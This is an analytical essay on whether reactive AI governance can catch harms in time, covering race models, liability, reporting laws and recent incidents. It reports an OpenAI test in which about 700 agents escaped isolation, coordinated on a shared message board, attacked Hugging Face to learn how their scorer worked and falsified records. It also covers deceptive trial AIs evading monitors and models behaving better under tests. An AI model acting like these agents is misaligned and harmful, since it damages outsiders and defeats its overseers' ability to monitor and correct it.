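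*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the race formally. Teams need a certain number of rounds to win a large prize, and they earn a small benefit in each round. Safe teams pay for precautions and move at normal speed. Unsafe teams skip the precautions and move faster, but they risk a disaster that wipes out their winnings. They may also get caught in any round and lose that round's benefit. Simulated teams tend to copy whichever strategy is doing well. One strategy starts safe and then copies its rival's last move.

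In a short race, the prize outweighs everything else. One set of simulations used a prize of 10,000 over 100 rounds, or 100 per round, against an ordinary benefit of 4. In an example where unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, a race between unsafe teams ends sooner, but they keep the winnings only if no disaster strikes. Once the risk of disaster exceeds one-third, they would all do better if everyone were safe. But an unsafe team racing a safe one takes the whole prize instead of half, which keeps unsafe behaviour dominant until the risk exceeds about 78%. Between 33% and 78%, the teams end up unsafe even though they would all prefer everyone to be safe. Adding more teams raises the 78% threshold.

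The results on punishment fit the small model above. In the long race, the chance of being found out is a large part of what keeps teams safe, and a penalty that carries over into later rounds works as well as certain detection. In the short race, extending the penalty through every later round changes nothing, because teams want the prize and care little about the benefits they would lose on the way.

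Han and colleagues also find conditions in which regulators should leave unsafe development alone or even encourage it. That conclusion doesn't carry over easily to public policy, because the model measures welfare by the teams' average payoff and leaves out people outside the race. In the basic version a disaster hurts only the team that caused it, and in an extension the racing teams share the damage. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) raises another doubt, noting that existing models mostly assume the winner takes everything, when several advanced AI systems might instead coexist. It also lists as an open question how public scandals affect developers' incentives, and the case for deterrence depends heavily on the answer.

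There is little evidence about how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The race lasted at least five rounds, and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round. The unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more immediately, but it raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

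The two main predictions failed. People played unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. In unplanned analyses, people were more likely to play unsafe just after their opponent had done so. They also tended to do so more when they were behind, though that pattern was weaker and depended on what both players had just done. If companies behave the same way, raising a penalty that is already heavy may achieve less than showing each company that its rivals are being careful. But these were 338 individuals in a stylised game, and a company with a legal department may pay closer attention to the size of a penalty.

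### Harms that no company could pay for

A company can't lose more than it owns. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it can't afford to compensate its victims in full, a weakness of liability that Shavell described in 1984. The problem is especially severe for AI because some of the feared harms are so large. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer worth less than $1 trillion can choose between releasing a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage and a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. If it must pay for any harm it causes, either disaster would bankrupt it, so it has no financial reason to prefer the safer release.

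In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets might cause a $200 billion catastrophe, and it chooses among three safety programmes. The table assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was.

| Safety programme | Cost of the programme | Chance of catastrophe | Company's total expected cost | Total expected cost to everyone |
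|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The company does best with the basic programme, which is the worst of the three for everyone else. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives a better incentive. Under negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so precautions can save it from paying at all. In this example, whether that works depends on what a court would accept as reasonable care. If the advanced programme were enough, the company would choose it, since $50 million is less than $60 million. If the court insisted on the comprehensive programme, the company would do better to buy the basic one and risk bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan accepts that the problem remains severe under negligence.

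*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports strong evidence from environmental law that, as economists' models predict, companies behave differently when they could not pay for the damage they might do.

Liability can even make a company more reckless after an accident. A developer that expects a ruinous judgment in two years may gamble on a risky new product that could earn enough to save it, since it would otherwise go bankrupt anyway. Ramakrishnan worries that a developer in financial trouble might race even faster towards superhuman AI for this reason.

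### Weil's proposal to charge for near misses

In 2024, Anthropic told California lawmakers debating SB 1047, an AI safety bill, that it favoured deterrence and "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes" over enforcing rules before any harm occurred. The law professor Gabriel Weil replied in *Your AI Breaks It?* that nobody can sue after human extinction, and that even a disaster that killed a million people would cost more than any company and its insurers could pay.

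Weil's alternative is to make companies pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposed that courts award punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victims, when an AI system does harm that the company can afford to pay for, but in a way that suggests the system could easily have caused a catastrophe. The company would pay for the risk it took as well as for the harm it did.

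*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) gives a worked example. An AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or pressures people into joining. It hides this from the humans in charge and from another AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million, and the company pays about 200 times the ordinary damages.

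This would fix the weakest point of the deterrence model, because the penalty arrives while the company still exists and a court can still collect it. Weil stresses that companies change their behaviour because they expect to pay, so he wants legislatures to announce the rule before the first case. But it works only if near misses happen, people recognise them, and courts set roughly the right damages for them.

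Setting the right award is harder than the example suggests. An award of $2 billion covers the full catastrophic risk only if the near miss was certain to happen and to end in a successful lawsuit. If the chance of that was one in ten, the company could expect to pay only $200 million, and the award would have to be $20 billion to cover the risk. The rarer near misses are, the larger each award has to be, until the company can't pay the award either.

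Weil accepts this limit. If there are 1,000 warning shots (survivable incidents that reveal a larger danger of the same kind) for each catastrophe, he estimates that punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. If there are only 10, the damages probably won't deter the most extreme risks. He doubts that warning shots will be so rare, but he recognises that a system might behave safely until it could cause a catastrophe, which Bostrom called a treacherous turn. Such a system would produce few warning shots, so the proposal would be weakest against one of the dangers it is meant to address.

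Companies might also respond to the charge in the wrong way. Weil concedes that the cheapest way to prevent small accidents may do little to prevent large ones. A developer might train a model not to deceive trial volunteers without making it any more trustworthy elsewhere, leaving most of the danger in place but no evidence of it. Ramakrishnan objects more broadly that any liability discourages companies from looking for risks, because records of what they find can become evidence against them. Near-miss damages would probably make this worse, since the same incident could cost a company $10 million if it looked like an ordinary accident and $2 billion if the company's own tests showed what it might have become.

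Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects to the proposal mainly on practical grounds. The proposal may violate constitutional due process and would require a major change in the law of punitive damages. Small harms that reliably indicate catastrophic risk may be hard to find. Juries would produce erratic estimates, and developers would learn so little from the awards about what to fix that a good legal team might look like a better investment than safety research. Weil agrees that courts now usually require malice or recklessness and are reluctant to award many times the ordinary damages, but he points out that state courts or legislatures could change those rules. He also replies that every safety policy depends on some estimate of the risk, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. This is a fair answer to anyone who prefers regulators' guesses, but it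 doesn't make a single jury's estimate for a one-in-500 catastrophe reliable.

Some harms are outside the proposal. If one laboratory releases research that helps its competitors catch up, and another rushes out an unsafe product in response, Weil sees no plausible way to sue the first. Courts would also struggle to collect from foreign developers with few local assets, and governments that build AI themselves have less to fear from lawsuits.

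### Making developers pay before anything goes wrong

Weil would back up near-miss damages with compulsory liability insurance and require more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities. An insurer that prices risk well charges for it from the start, so even a company that could never pay for a disaster has a reason to reduce the chance of one. The insurance has to be compulsory because such a company gains little by insuring against losses that would mostly fall on others. Weil admits that this is partly a preventive rule, since a developer that could neither obtain cover nor set aside enough capital couldn't release its model.

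Insurers may not want to cover catastrophic AI losses. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think-tank analysis from CSIS, argues that insurers are already regulating American AI by withdrawing from it. It cites a news report that state commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Those are ordinary business policies, but insurers that avoid everyday AI losses seem unlikely to choose to cover catastrophic ones.

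Trout proposes that the government act as the insurer. Developers of the largest models would pay a fee for each training run, based on how risky experts judged such models to be. The experts would include developers. To encourage honesty, a scoring system would reward answers that turned out to be more common than the respondents had predicted. A fee that does not vary with risk gives developers no reason to take care. Under the American nuclear programme, the government set fees by a plant's maximum power output, so running the plant more safely did not lower its fee. Trout notes that the financial case for government insurance fails for existential risks, because a government could not pay for those either.

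Ramakrishnan considers stronger penalties, including extra damages for developers that fail to investigate harms and personal liability for directors who do not hire independent auditors, but doubts they would be enough. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* for regulating AI through tort law, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. By 2026 he thought they were appearing, and he called for laws that require developers to look for risks and let independent experts check their work before anyone is hurt.

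## Which harms can be noticed and understood in time

Deterrence and learning both depend on premise 3, that early harms can be detected and understood. This premise is easier to judge when split into four tests.

1. Someone notices that something has gone wrong.
2. Someone traces it to an AI system.
3. Someone measures it well enough to judge its size.
4. Someone able to act understands it.

A harm can pass one test and fail the next. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) reports that prices in Germany's fuel market rose without any explicit coordination when pricing algorithms began reacting to one another. Drivers could see the price at the pump, but no single algorithm had gone wrong. An auditor might trace unfair rejections to a hiring tool without knowing how many people lost jobs because of it. Engineers might measure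 a fault precisely, but in terms that the official who could order a recall doesn't understand. Even a harm that passes all four tests may get no response, as happened for years with dinitrophenol.

The table applies the tests to three AI harms and one older harm, from leaded petrol.

| Case | Noticed | Traced to its source | Measured | Understood by someone able to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car collision | At once | Usually within days | One crash easily, the overall risk slowly | Yes, if the company is candid |
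| Leaded petrol | Poisoned workers at once, harm to children after decades | Slowly | Only by comparing many children | Late |
| Covert persuasion by a chatbot | Probably not by its users | Only with access to the chatbot | Only by experiment or something close to one | Unlikely before someone measures it |
| Model that behaves better when it recognises a test | Not from the test | Possible once it misbehaves in use | The test understates it | The test result may mislead them |

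### Collisions and leaded petrol

A self-driving car's collision happens in public, at a known time and place, and the car's sensors record it. Since 2021 the American road safety regulator has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The fourth test still depends on what the company tells officials. In 2023 Cruise sent the regulator a crash report that didn't mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

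Even for driverless cars, measuring the overall risk takes time. Crashes kill a little over one person for every 100 million miles that Americans drive. A driverless fleet would have to cover roughly 250 million miles without a death before anyone could be 95% confident that its death rate was lower. Injuries are more common, so companies such as Waymo can compare their injury rates with those of human drivers much sooner.

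Leaded petrol did one harm that was easy to see and another that was not. American companies began selling it in 1923 because a lead additive made engines run more smoothly. In 1924 several workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning, and newspapers reported the deaths straight away. The industry suspended sales while a committee appointed by the Surgeon General investigated. In 1926 the committee found no good grounds for a ban, provided that companies followed safety rules. It also asked for more research, and for decades the industry paid for most of that research.

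The damage to children was much harder to notice. No child collapsed from breathing exhaust fumes, and since everyone had some lead in their body, doctors tended to treat typical levels as natural. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that typical levels were far above natural ones. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues compared children with high and low levels of lead in their baby teeth and found that the high-lead group scored about four points lower on IQ tests. The United States finished removing lead from fuel for road vehicles in 1996, 73 years after sales began.

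A four-point difference is too small to notice in one child, whose score might change that much from one test to the next. But in a population where scores average 100 with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15, lowering everyone's score by four points nearly doubles the share below 70, from about 2.3% to about 4.2%.

The researcher John Wentworth uses leaded petrol as a warning about AI in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). He argues that a laboratory test would not have revealed the problem, because it would have had to run for decades on a large scale, as public use of the fuel in effect did.

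### Covert persuasion

A chatbot that quietly pushed its users towards a political view would be harder still to catch, because its effect would be spread across many people, each with other reasons for changing their mind. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how large such an effect might be. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that, without telling them, argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

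The covert chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36, equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because they usually assign people to openly persuasive conversations, which chatbots can't force anyone to have.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than championship debaters and professional canvassers across 18,978 such conversations (*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*). But Simon (2026) argues that getting someone's attention is the difficult part (*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*). The covert chatbot already had its users' attention and still changed their views very little.

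This is good evidence that the effect is small, at least for one policy over eight weeks. It is less reassuring about whether anyone would notice the effect. One percentage point among 100 million users is a million people. The experiment's chatbot also argued against whatever each person already believed, so some people moved one way and some the other. If a company or government pushed everyone in the same direction, the shifts would not cancel out.

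It is unclear who would detect this without an experiment. Users probably wouldn't. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), a study of persuasive AI avatars, cites earlier research which found that people seldom recognise manipulative turns in a conversation. A typical opinion poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so a one-point shift would look like noise. Comparing the users of two different chatbots would not settle it either, because people choose their chatbots and the two groups may have differed from the start.

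Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla could isolate the effect because they assigned the chatbots at random. Even with random assignment, a simple comparison of two groups would need roughly 13,600 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift as small as 0.034 standard deviations, though asking people's opinions beforehand can reduce that number a lot. Outside an experiment, the company is best placed to detect such a shift, but it may also be responsible for it.

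Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no real-world evidence of AI persuasion that matches the results in studies. This is informative about open political campaigns, because a campaign with such an effective tool should be winning votes with it. It is less informative about covert persuasion, because a small hidden effect would leave little evidence.

### Models that recognise a test

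Developers test models before release partly to find faults before the public does. This fails if a model recognises the test and behaves better during it. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly detected official emissions tests and cut pollution while they lasted. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring exhaust on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

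If training rewards good behaviour under observation, an AI model could learn to tell when it is being observed, even if nobody programmed it to. The Chinese news site ifeng Tech (2026) reported that tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found that models sometimes act differently depending on whether they are being monitored. This makes a clean test result less convincing, although reacting to monitoring isn't quite the same as recognising a test.

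Passing a safety test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if dangerous models can recognise the test. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, safe models always pass, and the test catches 80% of dangerous ones. The chance that a model is dangerous then falls from 10% to about 2% once it passes. It falls only to about 6% if half of the dangerous models recognise the test and always pass, and it stays at 10% if all of them do.

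People could instead monitor models in use, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, an AISI study (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

### Wentworth's broken loops

Wentworth's essay describes what he calls the iterative design loop, in which people try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. He thinks humanity will probably survive advanced AI if this loop works, so he focuses on ways it could break. A sudden jump in capability and a model that deceives its developers were already familiar examples, but he thinks some other, more ordinary failures are at least as likely.

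People may have an incentive to hide problems. Wentworth imagines a software executive who rewards programmers for reducing the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers fix some faults, but they also stop the software from reporting others. Customers see no improvement, and the executive can no longer tell what is wrong.

He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does the same thing. People rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more common. This corrects the mistakes people notice, but it may also reward answers containing mistakes they miss. Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, later gave this worry some support in the lecture series *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), where he argues that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

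People may also not know what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI model to design a cheap fusion generator for the garage. The design works, and its owner shares it online without asking whether anyone could turn it into a bomb. Testing how well it generates power would not answer that question. Asking an adviser, human or AI, helps only if people can tell good advice from bad. Wentworth compares people who can't to a medieval lord who has never heard of gunpowder and doesn't know enough to judge between two conflicting explanations of what it does.

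Slow feedback is the problem with leaded petrol. By the time anyone can see the result, the product is everywhere.

Finally, people may measure the wrong thing. Wentworth quotes an earlier essay by Christiano that contrasts easily measured goals with the goals people really have. It is easier to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to persuade someone than to help them work out what is true. Trial and error improves whatever people measure. If police reduce reported crime by discouraging complaints, the statistics will show success, and each round will reinforce the mistake.

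Wentworth answers the objection that organisations hide problems all the time and the world carries on. He says that important problems often become public only after a disaster, and that society has survived because twentieth-century technology made it hard to kill everyone. This is a fair defence of his view about extinction, but it also concedes a good deal to reactive governance, because people who survive a disaster can still respond to the hidden fault that caused it. The danger is faults that stay hidden until they cause a disaster too large to survive.

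*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) imagines a very cautious team trying to make a fairly well-behaved AI system fully corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it. The essay roughly estimates an 11% chance of success, but argues that nobody can know in advance that the effort is bound to fail. Tests can provide useful evidence without proving that it worked. A teacher can't see inside a student's head, but can check whether the student understands algebra by setting harder problems, leaving the room and asking for an explanation in the student's own words. Researchers could likewise try to convince an AI system that nobody is watching and then see what it does.

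Wentworth answered in the comments that people who measure an easy substitute for what they care about usually misunderstand how the two are related, and may not even revise their beliefs in the right direction. He acknowledged that some fields avoid this problem, for example when enough customers can recognise a bad product and stop buying it.

That exception covers a lot of ordinary AI harm. Customers can tell when a booking agent books the wrong flight, and the company will hear about it. They are much less able to judge whether a chatbot's medical advice was sound, or whether it has been nudging their political views. Wentworth is too pessimistic if he means that indirect evidence is generally useless, since Needleman's measurements of baby teeth were indirect evidence too. But people had to choose that measure carefully and check it against something they cared about, which took more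 than half a century.

### Wei Dai's distinction

Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, asks what happens when people fix only the problems they can see. He calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they probably won't release an AI system, or allow its release, until the problem appears to be solved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so they may go ahead before it is solved. A legible problem, unlike a legible harm, may not have hurt anyone yet.

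Wei Dai argues that if legible problems delay a system's release, solving them brings the release forward and leaves less time to work on everything else. Suppose a developer can see seven problems with a system but can't see another three, and will release it once the seven are solved. If solving them takes two years instead of five, anyone working on the other three loses three years. For catastrophic risks, he therefore thinks work on highly legible problems may do little good or even cause harm. He also argues that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

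*Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025) lists problems such as AI concentrating power and resources, and attackers having a lasting advantage over defenders. Many of the listed problems are philosophical, and accident reports are unlikely to reveal them.

Several commenters doubted that leaders would hold back a system because of a problem they understood. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, caused the "MechaHitler" scandal. If leaders release systems anyway, solving legible problems doesn't speed up releases much, so the case for solving them is strong. But that would count against premise 4, because people with power would be seeing a problem and not correcting it.

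Another commenter notes that legibility comes in degrees, so working on a half-understood problem may be the best way to explain it to others. Wei Dai also acknowledges an argument, which he attributes to Christiano, that people may need to solve some legible problems first to learn how to solve the obscure ones.

His claim seems too strong as general advice, because faults that people understand still injure people and are worth fixing. It is more persuasive as a warning to governments that react to harm. They mostly correct faults that people already understand, and succeeding at that can give them false confidence about the rest.

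### Reporting laws

Reporting laws require companies to tell officials what they know about a harm, which helps mainly with the fourth test. They can also help officials trace and measure harms, since three companies may each dismiss an incident as a fluke when a regulator with all three reports would recognise a pattern. As of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted reporting duties for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

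Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act a year later. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Whistleblowers can also report to the AI Office anonymously. By November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

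A voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, sets firmer deadlines. Companies that sign it must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that their model was involved, a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, a death within ten and most other serious harms within fifteen.

Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, an article on the website of the legal research institute LawAI, points out that lawmakers wrote the Act's definition of a serious incident for AI systems with a specific purpose and never adapted it to general-purpose models. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. "Property"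 seems to mean physical objects, in which case a model that breaks into a company's computers and damages nothing physical has not caused a serious incident.

The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice try to close the gap by including serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither binds the courts. It is also uncertain how far the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, but not an incident two months earlier in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

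The definition also requires something to have gone wrong already. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* observes that this fits awkwardly in a law otherwise based on risk. A near miss may not count, even though it can warn a regulator before anyone is harmed. Herbosch wants the AI Office to make clear that companies must report near misses that reveal a material increase in systemic risk.

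California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Its thresholds are high. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm counts as catastrophic only if it involves at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. LawAI objects that developers can't make that judgement with confidence.

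State officials said that even the Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but its amended definition of an incident closely follows California's.

Reporting deadlines don't speed up detection, because they run only from when the developer learns of the incident. A developer that doesn't look for incidents may never have to report any. When models under test attacked outsiders in mid-2026, detection took at least several days and sometimes weeks or months, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*. GovAI says the public learned of the recent incidents through independent researchers, government evaluators and voluntary disclosures by AI companies and their victims, even though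 reporting laws were already in force.

LawAI has proposed amendments to SB 53, after an executive order directed state agencies to recommend changes. The amendments would require developers to report observable events, such as a model escaping its controls or carrying out a cyberattack, even if no one was hurt. Developers would also have to report near misses and maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. State investigators could demand records and testimony, and could warn other developers with the same weakness. Under the current law, officials can't share a report with those developers, and the public gets only an annual summary.

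These changes would catch many more incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. They would help less with covert persuasion or a model that recognises when it is being tested, because the developer may not know that anything is wrong. For dangers that have not yet produced an incident, LawAI proposes quarterly reports on each category of catastrophic risk, with an update within 24 hours if a risk rises substantially.

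## What happened after four recent AI harms

Premise 4 of the repeated-game argument is that someone with power corrects the harms that people notice. Four recent cases test this premise. The table separates companies' voluntary responses from the first binding action, meaning one that a company can't legally ignore, such as a ban or a statute. The response lag is the time from the first known harm to that action.

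| Case | First harm | Who noticed | First company action | First binding action | Response lag | Still uncorrected in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo cars in freeway work zones | 18 May 2026, again on 5 November | Passengers and police | Paused freeway rides, May | California freeway ban, 11 November | 177 days from May, 6 days from November | Waymo had yet to show that its cars could handle closures |
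| Grok's sexualised images | Late December 2025 | Women in the images, other users of X | Limited the feature to paying users, 9 January 2026 | Indonesia's block, 10 January; EU ban, 2 December | About two weeks; about 11 months | Images already copied, similar tools outside the EU |
| Chatbots and minors | November 2023 | Parents | New safety features, October 2024 | New York law, 5 November 2025 | About two years | Eight states' claims against OpenAI |
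| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11 July 2026, after signs from 8 May | Hugging Face | Contained the agents, 20 July | None that limits testing; Federal Trade Commission demands for documents, October | 147 days on 5 December, and still running | No new limits on such tests, no investigator with legal powers |

### Waymo's freeway ban

Waymo's driverless cars have carried passengers on California freeways since November 2025. On 18 May 2026, seven of them drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes a passenger who thought he was about to die when his car sped up past construction signs that month. Waymo paused its freeway rides, recalled almost 3,900 cars in June to change their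 software, and returned to freeways in July.

On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic, as Kelety (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from all the state's freeways, although the cars in the closure had hit nobody.

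The DMV could move that fast because Waymo needs its permit to operate. Potter (2026) explains in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the agency added a freeway restriction to the permit without first having to prove an injury or win a lawsuit. It had adopted rules on 28 April that let it restrict one part of a company's service. In 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits altogether, 22 days after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. A narrower power is easier to use after a near miss because the company can continue the rest of its business. Waymo still provides more than half a million trips a week on ordinary streets, but it must show that its cars can handle work zones and emergency vehicles before they return to freeways.

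Counted from May, though, the lag was almost six months. The DMV said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo's fixes. The last step of the corrective loop, checking that the correction worked, broke down, because it became clear that the fixes had failed only when cars drove into another work zone. The DMV's authority also ends at the state line. Waymo has stopped using freeways in other states too, but that was the company's own decision, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

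### Grok's images and the EU ban

In late December 2025, users of the social network X discovered that its chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs of real women, and some children, to remove or shrink their clothes. Grok posted the results in public, so the victims could see what it had done. On 9 January, X limited the feature to paying subscribers, which critics saw as charging for abuse. Five days later, the company announced that Grok would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing.

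Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia followed the next day. Both lifted their blocks within weeks, after X promised safeguards. The European Commission already had authority over X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and opened formal proceedings on 26 January. Such proceedings can be slow. The Commission opened an earlier case against X in December 2023 and took two years to issue a first fine, of €120 million.

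Banning the tools themselves required new legislation. Lawmakers added the ban to the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. The Commission had proposed the package in November 2025, before the scandal, largely to simplify and delay parts of the AI Act. The ban covers "nudification" tools and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and has applied since 2 December 2026 (*AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*). Without a bill already going through the EU's institutions, the ban would probably have taken much longer than 11 months.

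### Chatbots and minors

The slowest binding response so far followed the most serious of these harms. A 13-year-old girl in Colorado died by suicide in November 2023, and a 14-year-old boy in Florida in February 2024. Both had talked at length with chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets users converse with invented characters. The boy's mother found his conversations after his death and sued in October 2024, and the company announced new safety features that month. The girl's parents sued in September 2025, so her earlier death became public much later. Another family sued OpenAI in August 2025, and OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats.

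New York's law on companion chatbots took effect on 5 November 2025. It requires companies to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and to remind users that they are not talking to a person. A California law followed in January 2026, with specific protections for minors and a right for injured people to sue. That month Character.AI and Google, which had close business ties, agreed to settle with several families. A settlement compensates a family, but it doesn't establish whether the chatbot caused the harm or set a rule for other companies. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

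Italy's data protection authority had acted sooner, without a death to prompt it. In February 2023 it used existing privacy law to order Replika, another companion chatbot, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of the risk to children.

### How OpenAI missed the signs

The break-in at Hugging Face has led to much official activity but few binding measures. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack computer systems. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a highly persistent model meant only for internal research. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes three occasions before the break-in when its staff noticed something wrong.

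Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and unauthorised internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in a cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity crashed an internal system, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI shut that system down, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July.

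The next day agents got out by another route. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, and on 17 July OpenAI contacted it, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was safe. OpenAI did not connect the break-in to its own tests until 20 July, after an alert about agents attacking its internal systems. It stopped the tests that day, announced its role on 21 July, and by 25 July had halted all training and use of the internal model.

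Two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, people at OpenAI had noticed the agents' behaviour and traced it to a particular test. They could have ended the test but decided not to. OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the importance of the message board, and that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. The problem was detectable in May, but the people who needed to understand it didn't until July. The delay may also have made things worse, because the internal model was in training while agents had access to an earlier message board.

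Safeguards meant to prevent harm slowed Hugging Face's own response to the attack. Leading American models refused to analyse the attack data because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the company used a Chinese open model, according to Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026).

### What outside investigators established

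OpenAI let two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another had shared a message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

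The agents were trying to fool the program that scored them, a much narrower aim than those numbers might suggest. Many of them had impossible tasks because of unintended faults in the test. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. They also believed it would check the records of their work and disqualify cheats. The investigators understood that OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully with what they already had.

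Some agents also learned to falsify their own records. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. This makes it harder to learn from such incidents, because investigators depend on those records to find out what happened.

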